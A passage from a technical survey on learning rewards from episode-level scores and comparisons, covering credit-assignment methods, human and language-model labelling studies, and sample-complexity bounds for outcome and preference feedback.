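Here T is the number of steps in the clip, α_t is the attention weight of step t, and R̂ is the predicted return, which is the sum of the predicted rewards. If a clip has a predicted return of 6 and its three steps have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the targets are 3, 1.8 and 1.2. The targets add up to the same return, so the comparisons still determine which clips are better.

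Since attention weights are never negative, all the targets in a clip have the same sign. In a clip where a very good step and a very bad one cancel out, every target is close to zero, which is wrong for both steps. Training on the comparisons can still move the learned rewards away from these targets, but the extra loss penalizes this.

Verma and Metcalf tested Hindsight PRIOR on six tasks with a robot arm and three walking tasks, with five runs each. They measured results relative to an agent trained on the true reward. Hindsight PRIOR had an average success rate of 0.66 on the arm tasks, compared with 0.56 for PEBBLE, and an average return of 0.59 on the walking tasks, compared with 0.48. On one task, Hindsight PRIOR with a fifth of the labels reversed did better than PEBBLE with perfect labels. Hindsight PRIOR also worked about as well with clips of 200 steps as with clips of 50.

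The attention weights were responsible for much of the gain. With equal weights, the method was only about as good as PEBBLE, and the extra loss is the variance of the rewards within a clip, which randomized return decomposition also penalizes. Another way of building knowledge of the environment into the reward network also improved on PEBBLE, but by less.

It is less clear why the attention weights help. Verma and Metcalf argue that people judge a clip by the few moments that best summarise it, and that a world model's predictions depend on the same moments. But the judges in their tests were programs that added up the true rewards, weighting every step equally. The gain therefore can't have come from matching human attention, and the method might do better or worse with real people.

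### Asking for reasons

People who compare two clips usually know why one was better, but that reason is lost if they record only their choice. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot in which people also ticked reasons for their choice, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". They trained the reward network to predict both the choice and the reasons. Each reason applies to a whole clip, so it doesn't show at which steps that quality mattered.

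The researchers added the learned reward, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, to a handwritten reward for reaching the goal. They also tested penalising large rewards and sudden changes between neighbouring steps, which requires no extra work from people. Three annotators then compared the routes without knowing which policy had produced each one.

| Reward network trained on | Success rate (weight 0.1 / 0.2) | Share of blind comparisons won (weight 0.1 / 0.2) |
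|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 67% / 65% | 33% / 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 73% / 68% | 65% / 67% |
| Choices, with the penalty | 75% / 82% | 68% / 82% |
| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 78% / 73% | 67% / 80% |

Reasons clearly helped when there was no penalty, especially in the blind comparisons. But the penalty alone did at least as well, and adding reasons to it raised the success rate at one weight and lowered it at the other. With 350 comparisons and four test scenes, this is weak evidence that reasons are worth collecting.

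### Correcting a handwritten reward

Engineers can also write a reward by hand and use human comparisons only to learn a correction to it, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do in their work on repairing rewards. In one of their tasks, the handwritten reward is the average speed of traffic on a motorway. A policy trained on this reward makes self-driving cars block the slip road, which keeps motorway traffic fast but leaves other drivers stuck. Most of the reward is sensible, so the correction may need to change only a few kinds of step.

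The method adds two penalties to the cross-entropy loss. The first pushes the corrections to both episodes toward zero when the handwritten reward already ranks them correctly. The second applies when the ranking is wrong and pushes only the correction to the better episode toward zero, so the network mainly lowers the reward of the worse one. This suits handwritten rewards that are too generous to some bad behaviour, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the most common kind of error. The penalties fade during training in case the handwritten reward is wrong in some other way.

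On four tasks, including insulin dosing and pandemic restrictions, the method matched or beat every alternative tested, and it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons again came from a simulated judge. The method also requires an existing policy that behaves reasonably safely, because it learns mostly by comparing that policy's episodes with episodes from the policy being trained.

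## Choosing between scores and comparisons

A comparison needs two episodes and provides at most one bit of information, while a rating from 1 to 10 needs one episode and can provide up to 3.3 bits. Two scores also show which episode was better, so scores seem to contain all the information that comparisons do.

This argument holds for exact scores, such as a distance measured by a simulator or the share of tests a program passes. It fails when the score is a person's opinion, because people who compare two things do not usually rate each one and take the difference.

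### Exact returns

If the returns are exact, comparisons add no information, but they can still be easier to learn from. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* trained reward networks on simulated comparisons of clips and, separately, on the clips' true total rewards, using squared error. On the robot tasks, with 700 labels, the comparisons worked much better. The paper suggests this is because the size of the rewards varied so much. Squared error gives large returns most of the weight. For example, a 10% error on a return of 1,000 adds 10,000 times as much to the loss as a 10% error on a return of 10. On the Atari games, the paper limited the rewards so that the network in effect predicted only their sign, and with 5,500 labels neither method was consistently better.

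This experiment gives a good reason to rescale returns before fitting them. It is not evidence about human ratings, because a program supplied all the labels.

In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), Yu tested whether an agent performs worse when it sees only which of two exact returns is higher. The method runs several episodes from the same starting state and credits each action by how often the rest of its episode earns a higher return than the rest of the other episodes. Across six environments, with at least ten runs for each claim, Yu detected no loss of performance compared with using the returns themselves in the same way. Fitting a reward model to the same comparisons did no better, and did worse when step rewards explained the comparisons poorly.

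The exception is again when outcomes depend on chance. In Yu's example, a safe action is worth 0, while a gamble earns 1 nine times out of ten and loses 20 otherwise. An agent that learns from wins alone prefers the gamble, even though it averages −1.1.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) studied simulated ratings, which fall between exact scores and human ratings. In ten simulated environments, they rated each 50-step clip from 1 to 10 by dividing the range of returns into ten equal bands. They also generated comparisons, leaving out pairs with similar returns, and four other kinds of label. Comparisons had no general advantage, since other kinds of label matched or beat them across the environments. Adding noise made the learned rewards less accurate for both ratings and comparisons. But the noise was random error, so it didn't reproduce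 the main problems with real ratings, which are that some raters are stricter than others and some change their standards partway through.

### Ratings from people

A human rating has no natural zero. Suppose a generous rater adds 2 to every return in the small example, so that "A then B" scores 5, "A then C" scores 3 and "B then C" scores 4. Regression then gives A = 2, B = 3 and C = 1, so each reward is 1 too high. Comparisons of equal-length clips leave the same shared constant undetermined, and it does the same harm here if the agent can stop early. The regression can include an intercept, a number added once per episode rather than at each step. But it can separate the rater's extra 2 from the step rewards only if the data include episodes of different lengths. A rating of 4 for a single B would be enough to show that the extra 2 belongs to the episode and not to its steps.

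Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use, and their standards change. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) expect standards to change during training, because a rater has only poor episodes to tell apart early on, and later those same episodes all look equally bad. The usual remedy is to standardise the ratings by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. But if one rater happened to see worse episodes than another, standardising removes a real difference.

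Comparisons avoid these problems because a rater's generosity applies to both episodes. But a rater who sees two terrible episodes can only call one better or declare a tie, so the comparison doesn't record that both were terrible.

### Measuring the noise in each

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. In each, 100 workers either gave a number for every item or picked the higher item in each pair. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes, with a tie as half a mistake.

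| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
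| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures measure how often workers disagreed with each other. Comparing was more accurate and faster in all seven experiments. But the times are for the whole task, and a worker who compares items in pairs probably gives fewer answers, so the time saved per answer is smaller than it looks.

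Comparisons may not give better estimates even when people make fewer mistakes with them, because each comparison contains less information than a score. Shah and colleagues therefore also estimated the true values from the answers of five workers at a time. Using comparisons instead of scores roughly halved the squared error for distances, from 0.330 to 0.168, and reduced it from 0.508 to 0.444 for piano notes. For spelling mistakes, where comparing had improved accuracy only a little, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for scores.

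Their theory describes the same tradeoff. Each item has a true quality, and every score or comparison adds normally distributed noise to it, with standard deviation σ_c for scores and σ_o for comparisons. With n labels spread evenly over d items, the average squared error per item is

$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: } k\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

where k depends on how widely the true qualities vary relative to the noise. Both errors shrink at the same rate as n grows, so a larger budget does not change which label is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) draws the same conclusion. Unfortunately, the bounds on k are very loose. They guarantee an advantage for comparing only if scores are at least nine times as noisy as comparisons, and an advantage for scoring only if scores have less than about a seventieth of the noise.

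Comparisons work well for separating episodes of similar quality but poorly for measuring large gaps, as a calculation for two episodes shows. In the calculation, a person silently rates both episodes and reports only which rating was higher. If the episodes are almost equally good, estimating the gap takes about 1.57 times as many of these choices as pairs of ratings. Comparing such episodes is therefore worthwhile if seeing them side by side makes the judgement at least a fifth less noisy than subtracting two separate ratings. If the true gap is three times the noise, nearly every choice comes out the same way, and the same precision takes almost 70 times as many choices as pairs of ratings.

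The choice between scores and comparisons depends on how noisy each is, so Shah and colleagues recommend first measuring the noise by collecting a few labels of each kind on items whose true values are known.

### A test that favoured ratings

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) studied both kinds of label, from their collection to their effect on the trained system. Sixteen students rated 800 machine translations of talks from German into English, one at a time, on a five-point scale. Fourteen others compared the same translations in 400 pairs.

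The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters, raw | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between raters, standardised | 0.28 | Not applicable |
| Agreement between raters, consistent raters only | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Agreement of raters with their own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |
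| Correlation of the learned reward with translation quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Translation score after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

People repeated their own judgements more reliably when comparing than when rating, although with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant. They also found comparing slightly easier. But the researchers could standardise the ratings, which they could not do with comparisons, and dropping inconsistent raters then helped ratings more. This left eight raters for ratings and five for comparisons.

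The final translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Ratings have only a small advantage over comparisons, but it also appeared when an automatic score replaced the human raters (28.2 for ratings against 27.8 for comparisons), so better agreement between raters cannot fully explain it. Ratings probably also helped because they showed how much better one translation was than another.

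These raters were fluent speakers who each judged many translations. Kreutzer and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to learn from 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale, which users of an online shop had given to about 70,000 translated product titles. The attempt failed, and the researchers blamed unreliable ratings. Each title had only about two ratings, too few to average out much of the error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) also warns that noise in real users' feedback can prevent learning altogether.

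### Ratings without a fixed scale

A method can collect ratings and use only their order. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) had people place single episodes in classes such as "bad", "okay" and "good", and fitted a reward so that each episode's predicted return fell in the band for its class. The method of Kharyal and colleagues replaces the bands with a ranking. It picks one episode from each class, ranks these episodes by predicted return, and penalises differences between this ranking and the order of the classes, so the classes need not be evenly spaced.

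Deriving comparisons from ratings makes efficient use of people's time. If someone sorts 100 episodes evenly into five classes, the ratings imply an order for 4,000 pairs. These comparisons are not independent, since one misjudged episode affects about 80 of them, and they don't show the order within a class. In tests on simulated robots, the method matched or beat earlier methods based on ratings and on comparisons. In a study with human raters, it also did better than White and colleagues' method, even though the raters differed considerably.

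It remains unclear whether people find rating or comparing easier. According to Kharyal and colleagues, White's participants found rating less tiring than comparing, while Kreutzer's found rating slightly harder. Short robot clips are probably easier to rate than long sentences with several kinds of error.

### How much better, as well as which is better

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tested scores against comparisons on the same answers. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt on a five-point scale, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained the same language model separately on each kind of label and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers.

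| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Choices only | 91.5 |
| Choices, with more weight on stronger preferences | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

Most of the gap between ratings and choices disappeared once the choices included how strongly annotators preferred one answer. The two kinds of label also complemented each other, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same rating. But the differences in the table are small, and each answer had a single reward, so the test does not show which label is better for dividing credit among steps.

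A model trained on the ratings also gave scores close to the original scale, where 4 meant perfectly helpful, so a developer could discard every answer below 3. The scores of the best comparison-trained model ran from −33.5 to 2.7 and did not correspond to the rating scale. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry model leaves an additive constant undetermined for each prompt, so a score of 0.8 can mean different things for different prompts. This does not matter when training only compares answers to the same prompt.

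The size of score differences matters most when a policy cannot be best at everything. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two language models that differ on three prompts. The first avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and the second has better style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one, though the first is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always pick the better model from comparisons alone. Their proof considers two people who agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree on which prompt matters more. Both people make the same choices, so any algorithm picks the same model for both, which is wrong for one of them.

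Knowing the order of the answers would be enough if a single model could give the best answer to every prompt, but in practice training involves tradeoffs. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 examples while training a language model directly on choices, and the model ended up worse than it started on 27 of them.

The proof assumes that choices reveal only the order of the options. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often people choose the worse option also reveals how much better the other one is. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that reward models learn some of this in practice, partly because they generalise from one pair to similar ones. Whitfill and Slocum object that datasets usually contain one choice per pair, and that certainty is a poor measure of importance. For example, the Bradley–Terry model would treat removing an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice as equally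 large improvements, because nearly everyone prefers the corrected answer in both cases. This second objection is strong because collecting more choices would not solve the problem.

They instead ask people how much money an improvement is worth. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements, which took about 6–10% longer than plain choices. They then fitted the difference between two rewards to the stated amount by minimizing squared error. In a small test with 401 cases, people stated their preferences on three prompts and said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for training on choices.

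The results of full training were less clear. Both methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighted by the stated amounts, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%, so the amounts directed training towards the cases people cared about. Training with the amounts did worse on questions of style, at 55.6% compared with 66.7%. Nobody paid the amounts they stated, and the researchers still had to rescale each person's amounts, so asking about money does not remove the problem of calibration.

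Asking people to rate how strongly they prefer one option on a short scale is simpler. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits these ratings with ordinal regression, which learns the boundaries between levels instead of assuming the levels are equally spaced. Its predictions were within one level of the human rating about 85% of the time.

### Language models as raters

Developers now often use a language model as the judge, and recent tests mostly favour comparisons. Yu found that language models were 7–10 percentage points more accurate when comparing than when scoring, and the gap was larger for the stronger judge. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports a similar result for models that judge robot behaviour. On 1,000 test cases, the correlation between its model's judgements and human judgements was 0.55 for comparisons and 0.42 for scores.

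One reason is that models use few distinct scores. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge that saw one agent episode at a time could only call it appropriate or inappropriate, while a judge that saw two could also prefer the one that based its answer on what its tools had returned. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that when answers were scored singly, the scores for a prompt covered only about a quarter of the available range. Stretching the scores to fill the range would enlarge the errors along with the differences. The developers also tried using the judge's confidence that one answer was better as the reward, but confidence doesn't measure how much better an answer is, and it was close to the maximum even when the answers were almost equally good.

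Comparing every pair of n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 calls to the judge, so 16 answers need 120 calls, whereas scoring each answer once needs 16. The Beam developers avoided this by comparing each answer with one fixed reference answer, on a five-level scale. They also kept the order of presentation the same for every answer to a prompt, so that any preference for the first or second position cancelled out. Yu instead compared all the episodes at only a few points in time, and a tenth of the comparisons was then enough.

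The type of error can matter more than the number of errors. When Yu reversed a quarter of the labels at random, learning collapsed. The same share of errors did little damage when the errors fell on nearly equal pairs or came from favoring one position in the pair. But nearly equal pairs can make up most of the data. In one test, a simulated craft had to land while meeting a requirement that the handwritten reward omitted. With a language model as judge, the craft met the requirement in all five runs but landed far less often than with perfect comparisons. Early in training, almost every attempt failed, and the judge could hardly tell one failure from another.

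### A decision table

| Source of the label | Noise | Scale | Cost | If episodes vary in length | Label to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument or exact checker | Little or none | Fixed, but rescale widely varying returns | Usually low | Scores determine the shared constant | Scores |
| A few careful raters who each judge many episodes | Moderate; drop inconsistent raters | Standardise for each rater | One episode per label | Fit an intercept and rate both short and long episodes | Ratings, with comparisons to separate ties |
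| Many raters who each judge a few episodes | High, with too few labels to correct each rater | No common scale | Two episodes per label, but often quicker answers | Include pairs of unequal length | Comparisons |
| People, when a few serious errors outweigh many small ones | Errors in strength as well as direction | Learn the boundaries between levels, or rescale stated amounts | Slightly more time than a plain choice | Include pairs of unequal length | Comparisons with a strength |
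| Language model | Close to chance on nearly equal pairs; may favour one position | Single scores bunch together | One call per episode with a fixed reference; many more for all pairs | Include pairs of unequal length and check for a bias towards longer answers | Comparisons with a fixed reference |

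## How many labelled episodes are needed

Theory can bound how many labelled episodes a learner needs before its policy is nearly optimal. The bounds apply to the hardest task in a broad class, and they leave out constant factors and usually logarithmic ones. They are therefore more useful for estimating how the number of episodes grows, for instance with episode length, than for predicting the number itself.

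### Sample complexity, regret and coverage

Sample complexity is the number of episodes needed to learn a policy whose expected return is within some tolerance ε of the best.

Regret suits an agent that collects its own data while it learns. It adds up, over K episodes, how far the expected return of each policy the agent used fell short of the best policy's:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_k) \big)$$

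In the small example, the best policy takes B twice for a return of 4, so every episode in which the agent plays "A then B" adds 1 to the regret. If regret over K episodes grows as c√K for some number c, the average shortfall per episode is c/√K. Picking at random one of the K policies the agent played gives that shortfall on average, so c²/ε² episodes are enough to bring the expected shortfall down to ε, and halving ε takes four times as many.

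Coverage matters when the dataset is fixed in advance. If a policy μ collected the data and we want to know how well another policy π would do, the coverage coefficient is

$$C(\pi) = \max_{h,\,s,\,a}\; \frac{p_\pi(h,s,a)}{p_\mu(h,s,a)}$$

where the top of the fraction is the probability that π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and the bottom is the same probability for μ. If π always takes an action that μ took one time in ten, and both reach the state equally often, C is at least 10. A low coefficient means good coverage.

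One could also compare the probabilities of whole episodes, but their ratio is usually enormous. Suppose each step has two possible actions and μ chose between them by tossing a coin. A policy that makes a fixed choice at every step has a step-level coefficient of 2, but its episode-level coefficient is 2^H, which is about a million for 20 steps.

### The first bounds

Efroni and colleagues gave regret bounds for learning from summed rewards. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can calculate how often a policy will visit each state-action pair on average. The policy's expected return is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the unknown reward for that pair. This makes the task a linear bandit, a well-studied problem in which each choice has a noisy payoff whose average is a linear function of unknown parameters.

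They adapted two standard strategies, both of which use the ridge regression estimate described earlier. Optimism adds a bonus to a policy's estimated return when that estimate is uncertain, then follows the policy with the highest total. Thompson sampling draws a random set of rewards around the estimate, with a wider spread where data are scarce, and follows the best policy for those rewards. In the table, S is the number of states and d is the number of unknown rewards, one for each state-action pair. Each step reward lies between 0 and 1.

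| Strategy | Transition probabilities | Regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Known | dH√K | Impractical |
| Thompson sampling | Known | d√d · H√K | Practical |
| Thompson sampling | Learned | d√d · H√H · √(SK) | Practical |

The costliest part of Thompson sampling takes about d³ operations per episode. A variant that performs it only occasionally has nearly the same regret.

A simpler approach skips the step rewards and makes all the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to the episode's score. Efroni and colleagues point out that where exploration is difficult, the number of episodes this approach needs can grow exponentially with the horizon.

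Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, later reduced the first bound in the table to d√(HK). Their algorithm first runs a mix of policies chosen so that no combination of rewards stays very uncertain. Because this bound lowers regret by a factor of √H, the same tolerance requires H times fewer episodes.

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, studied a weaker label, a single "good" or "bad" for each episode. They assume that the chance of "good" is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the episode's features. Their algorithm's regret also grows as √K, but it includes a factor of √κ, so the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to κ. Here κ is 1 divided by the slope of the logistic curve at its flattest relevant point. If the chance of "good" is always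 close to 50%, κ is about 4. If it can reach 99.995%, κ is about 22,000, because the labels are then nearly all the same.

The aim in this version is to earn as many "good" labels as possible, so the best policy may depend on the whole history. Suppose the sum is −3 before the last step, and the agent can either keep it or gamble on an equal chance of gaining or losing 2. Keeping it gives a 5% chance of "good" and gambling gives 14%. If the sum is +3, keeping it gives 95% and gambling 86%. The better action therefore depends on the sum so far, even when the current state is the same. Planning over whole histories takes a lot of computation. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient algorithm, but its guarantee requires extra assumptions and allows somewhat higher regret.

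### Why covering the steps is enough

Regression on the return in a fixed dataset finds step rewards whose totals are accurate for the kinds of episode that the data-collecting policy μ produced. Another policy may combine the same steps into episodes that are not in the data. If the learned rewards are too high at some steps and too low at others, these errors might cancel in the recorded episodes but add up in the new ones. Ruling this out apparently requires data that cover whole episodes.

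Jia and colleagues prove that covering the steps is enough. Let e(τ) be the error in the predicted return of episode τ. Their change-of-measure lemma states that, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[e(\tau)^2\big] \;\lesssim\; H^3\, C(\pi)\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[e(\tau)^2\big]$$

The proof uses the fact that errors can't cancel on every path through a well-visited state. Suppose a robot can reach a doorway by a left or a right route, and μ used both equally often. The learned reward is 1 too high on the left route and 1 too low on the right. For the totals to be correct, the rewards after the doorway would have to be 1 too low for robots that came from the left and 1 too high for those from the right. But step rewards depend only on the current state and action, and both groups are in the same state at the doorway and behave the same way after it. Whatever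 the later errors are, the average squared error of the totals is at least 1, so these rewards fit the scores badly.

The general argument has three steps:

1. Once the current state is known, what happened before it and what happens after it are independent. The variance of the total error is therefore the variance of the earlier part plus that of the later part. If the totals are accurate, both variances must be small at any state that μ visited often. The accumulated error on arrival is then almost the same number, c(s), whichever way the agent came.
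2. The same is true of the next state s′, so the error on the step between them is close to c(s′) − c(s). When the agent moves through well-visited states, these differences cancel and leave a small total, even if μ never took that particular path.
3. The argument fails at states that μ rarely visited. But π visits them at most C(π) times as often as μ did, so they are rare for π too.

The second step is potential-based shaping, with c as the potential. The learned step rewards may therefore be far from the true ones, but most of the difference is harmless because it leaves returns unchanged.

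From the lemma, Jia and colleagues derive a bound on the error in a policy's predicted return. With n scored episodes, it holds with probability 1 − δ:

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. An engineer can therefore fit rewards to half of the data, use them to label every step in the other half, and run any algorithm designed for step rewards. Even with true step rewards, the number of episodes has to grow in proportion to C/ε² in the worst case, so the only extra cost is a power of H.

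This simple method requires good coverage of every policy the algorithm might choose, because an error in the learned rewards could make any of them look better than it is. Jia and colleagues show that a cautious algorithm, which rates each policy by the least favourable rewards that fit the data, needs good coverage only of the best policy.

The result is much less useful for language models. Their state is all the text so far, so only one path leads to each state, and errors along that path can cancel out. The last state contains nearly the whole episode, so covering the steps is as hard as covering whole episodes.

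### The price of seeing only the total

Ren and Xie give an algorithm that needs about H⁴C/ε² episodes, and they prove that any algorithm needs at least about H⁴/ε² in the worst case. With step rewards, the corresponding lower bound from earlier work is H³/ε². They conclude that replacing step rewards with one total increases the number of episodes needed by a single factor of H.

When both bounds use the same reward scale, Ren and Xie's newer bound of H⁴C/ε² is lower by a factor of H than the one that follows from Jia and colleagues' result. The latter is H³C/ε² as stated, but Jia and colleagues scale the total return to lie between 0 and 1, whereas Ren and Xie let each step reward lie between 0 and 1, so the return can reach H. A tolerance of ε on Ren and Xie's scale is ε/H on Jia and colleagues' scale, and substituting ε/H for ε turns H³C/ε² into H⁵C/ε². The improvement comes from a sharper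 change-of-measure lemma, with H in place of H³, which controls only the average error. This is enough because a policy's expected return is itself an average.

If the tolerance ε is a fixed percentage of the maximum return, it grows in proportion to the episode length H. Doubling H then requires four times as many episodes if they are labelled with totals, and at least twice as many if they are labelled with step rewards.

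The lower bound for totals uses a task in which the agent passes through H states in a fixed order, so there are no transitions to learn. In each state, the agent chooses between two actions, one of which has a slightly higher average reward. μ chose between them with equal probability, so C is 2. The label is randomly either 0 or H, with the probability of H set so that the label equals the return on average.

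Noise in the label strongly affects how hard this task is. If each step reward were a random 0 or 1, the learner could see the separate rewards or their sum instead. The first two rows of this table come from the usual standard errors of averages and regressions, and the third comes from the theorem.

| What the learner sees | Standard deviation of the noise | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every step's reward, each 0 or 1 | 1/2 per step | H²/ε² |
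| The sum of those rewards | √H/2 | H³/ε² |
| One label, either 0 or H | H/2 | H⁴/ε² |

In this task, adding up the rewards multiplies the number of episodes needed by H, because the noise from all the other steps obscures each step's reward. The all-or-nothing label multiplies it by H again. If the score were the exact, noiseless sum of the average rewards, about H different episodes would be enough for any tolerance. The H⁴ figure is therefore realistic for a label such as "the patient recovered" but too pessimistic for a measured distance.

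The upper and lower bounds also match less closely than they appear to, because the notation hides a factor in the upper bound: the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. In this task, either of the two actions can be the better one at each step, so there are 2^H candidates. The logarithm of 2^H is proportional to H, so the bounds still differ by a factor of H.

All these results assume that the score is a sum. If the score is instead 1 only when every step succeeds, the number of episodes needed can grow as 2 to the power H, as the next section explains.

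### Agents that collect their own data

An agent that explores has no fixed dataset to cover its policies. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, use coverability instead, which is the lowest coverage coefficient that any single set of data could achieve for all policies at once. It is a property of the environment and does not depend on the rewards. For returns between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs about

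$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where d is now roughly the number of parameters in the reward and value functions. This is about H times as many as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards.

In each round, the algorithm optimistically chooses a reward function and a value function together that fit the data and predict a high return. It then runs H episodes. In the first, it follows the new policy for one step, then switches to a fixed reference policy. In the second, it switches after two steps, and so on.

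In a deterministic environment, a simpler method works. The Q-value of each step under the best policy is then exactly the step's reward plus the value of the next state, so the return is

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big[ Q^*(s_h,a_h) - V^*(s_{h+1}) \big]$$

The agent can fit Q-values directly to the scores, without a separate reward function, and needs only one episode per round. The bound is higher by a factor of H, but it requires fewer assumptions.

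If coverability is very high, however, learning from totals can take exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards, even in a task with only two steps. Chen and colleagues construct such tasks, in which rewards are d-dimensional and the agent already knows the transitions. About d²/ε² episodes are enough with step rewards, but the number needed with totals grows exponentially with d, even for a tolerance as loose as 0.1.

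A simplified example shows how adding two rewards can hide so much. In the first step, the agent picks a direction in d-dimensional space. Let x be the cosine of the angle between this direction and a secret one. The two rewards are

$$r_1 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 x, \qquad r_2 = \tfrac14 - \tfrac14 x + \max\!\big(0,\, x - \tfrac12\big)$$

The first reward changes steadily with x, so an agent that sees it can try d perpendicular directions and work out the secret one. In the total, the x terms cancel:

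$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac12 + \max\!\big(0,\, x - \tfrac12\big)$$

The total is exactly ½ unless the agent's direction is within 60 degrees of the secret direction. With 100 dimensions, a random direction has less than a one in ten million chance of being that close. Each failure also rules out almost none of the possible directions.

This does not contradict the polynomial bound, because coverability in such a task is itself exponential in d. With step rewards, the agent can learn quickly because each reward has a simple form, but the sum of the rewards may not have that form. Guarantees based on the form of the rewards may therefore fail when the agent sees only totals, although guarantees based on coverage still hold.

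### Bounds for comparisons

All three groups extend their results to comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The formulas are almost the same as for scores, but each has an extra factor that depends on how far apart two returns can be, and this factor can be larger than the rest of the bound. Apart from this factor, Jia and colleagues again get an error proportional to √(H³C/n), Ren and Xie again get H⁴C/ε², and Chen and colleagues again get C_cov H³/ε², with one episode in each pair coming from the reference policy.

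The error bound of Jia and colleagues includes the factor V·exp(2V), where V is the range of possible returns. The number of comparisons needed under this bound therefore includes the factor V²·exp(4V), which is about 55 for a range of 1 and about 12 billion for a range of 5. A range of 5 is not extreme, since people would still choose the worse of the two most different episodes about once in 150 times.

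Ren and Xie treat the factor as a constant of the preference model. Written out, it multiplies the number of comparisons by about

$$1 + \frac{2\,\big(e^{\gamma H} + 2 + e^{-\gamma H}\big)}{\gamma^2}$$

where γ measures how sharply people distinguish between returns, and is 1 in the formula used so far. For γ = 1, this is about 300 when H is 5 and 44,000 when H is 10. The growth is still exponential in the range of returns, though much slower than in the earlier bound.

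A smaller γ reduces the exponential but makes every choice closer to random. Even at the best γ, about 2.4/H, the factor is roughly 4.6H², so the theorem requires about H⁶ comparisons instead of H⁴. The extra H² probably comes from the proof, which weights errors in the rewards and errors in the values equally. Chen and colleagues likewise omit a constant that depends on how sharp the judgements are.

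The exponential arises because comparisons measure large gaps poorly. Jia and colleagues consider it a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model, not a weakness of their proof. But the bounds use the largest possible gap for every pair. If an episode has 100 steps that each give 0 or 1 at random, two returns can differ by as much as 100 but typically differ by about 7. Comparing episodes of similar quality, or shorter clips, keeps the gaps small.

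### Scoring an episode in parts

A person could label a few segments of each episode, which gives more labels than one per episode but fewer than one per step. Du and colleagues divide each episode into m segments of equal length and study how much this speeds up learning, which depends on the kind of label.

The first kind is a thumbs up or down, with the chance of a thumbs up given by the logistic function of the segment's total reward. If no step reward is larger than r_max, their regret bound contains the factor

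$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{H\, r_{\max}}{2m}\Big)$$

They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size. With 100 steps and a maximum reward of 0.5, the factor is about 72 billion with one label per episode, 148 when each episode is split into five segments, and 3.5 when it is split into twenty.

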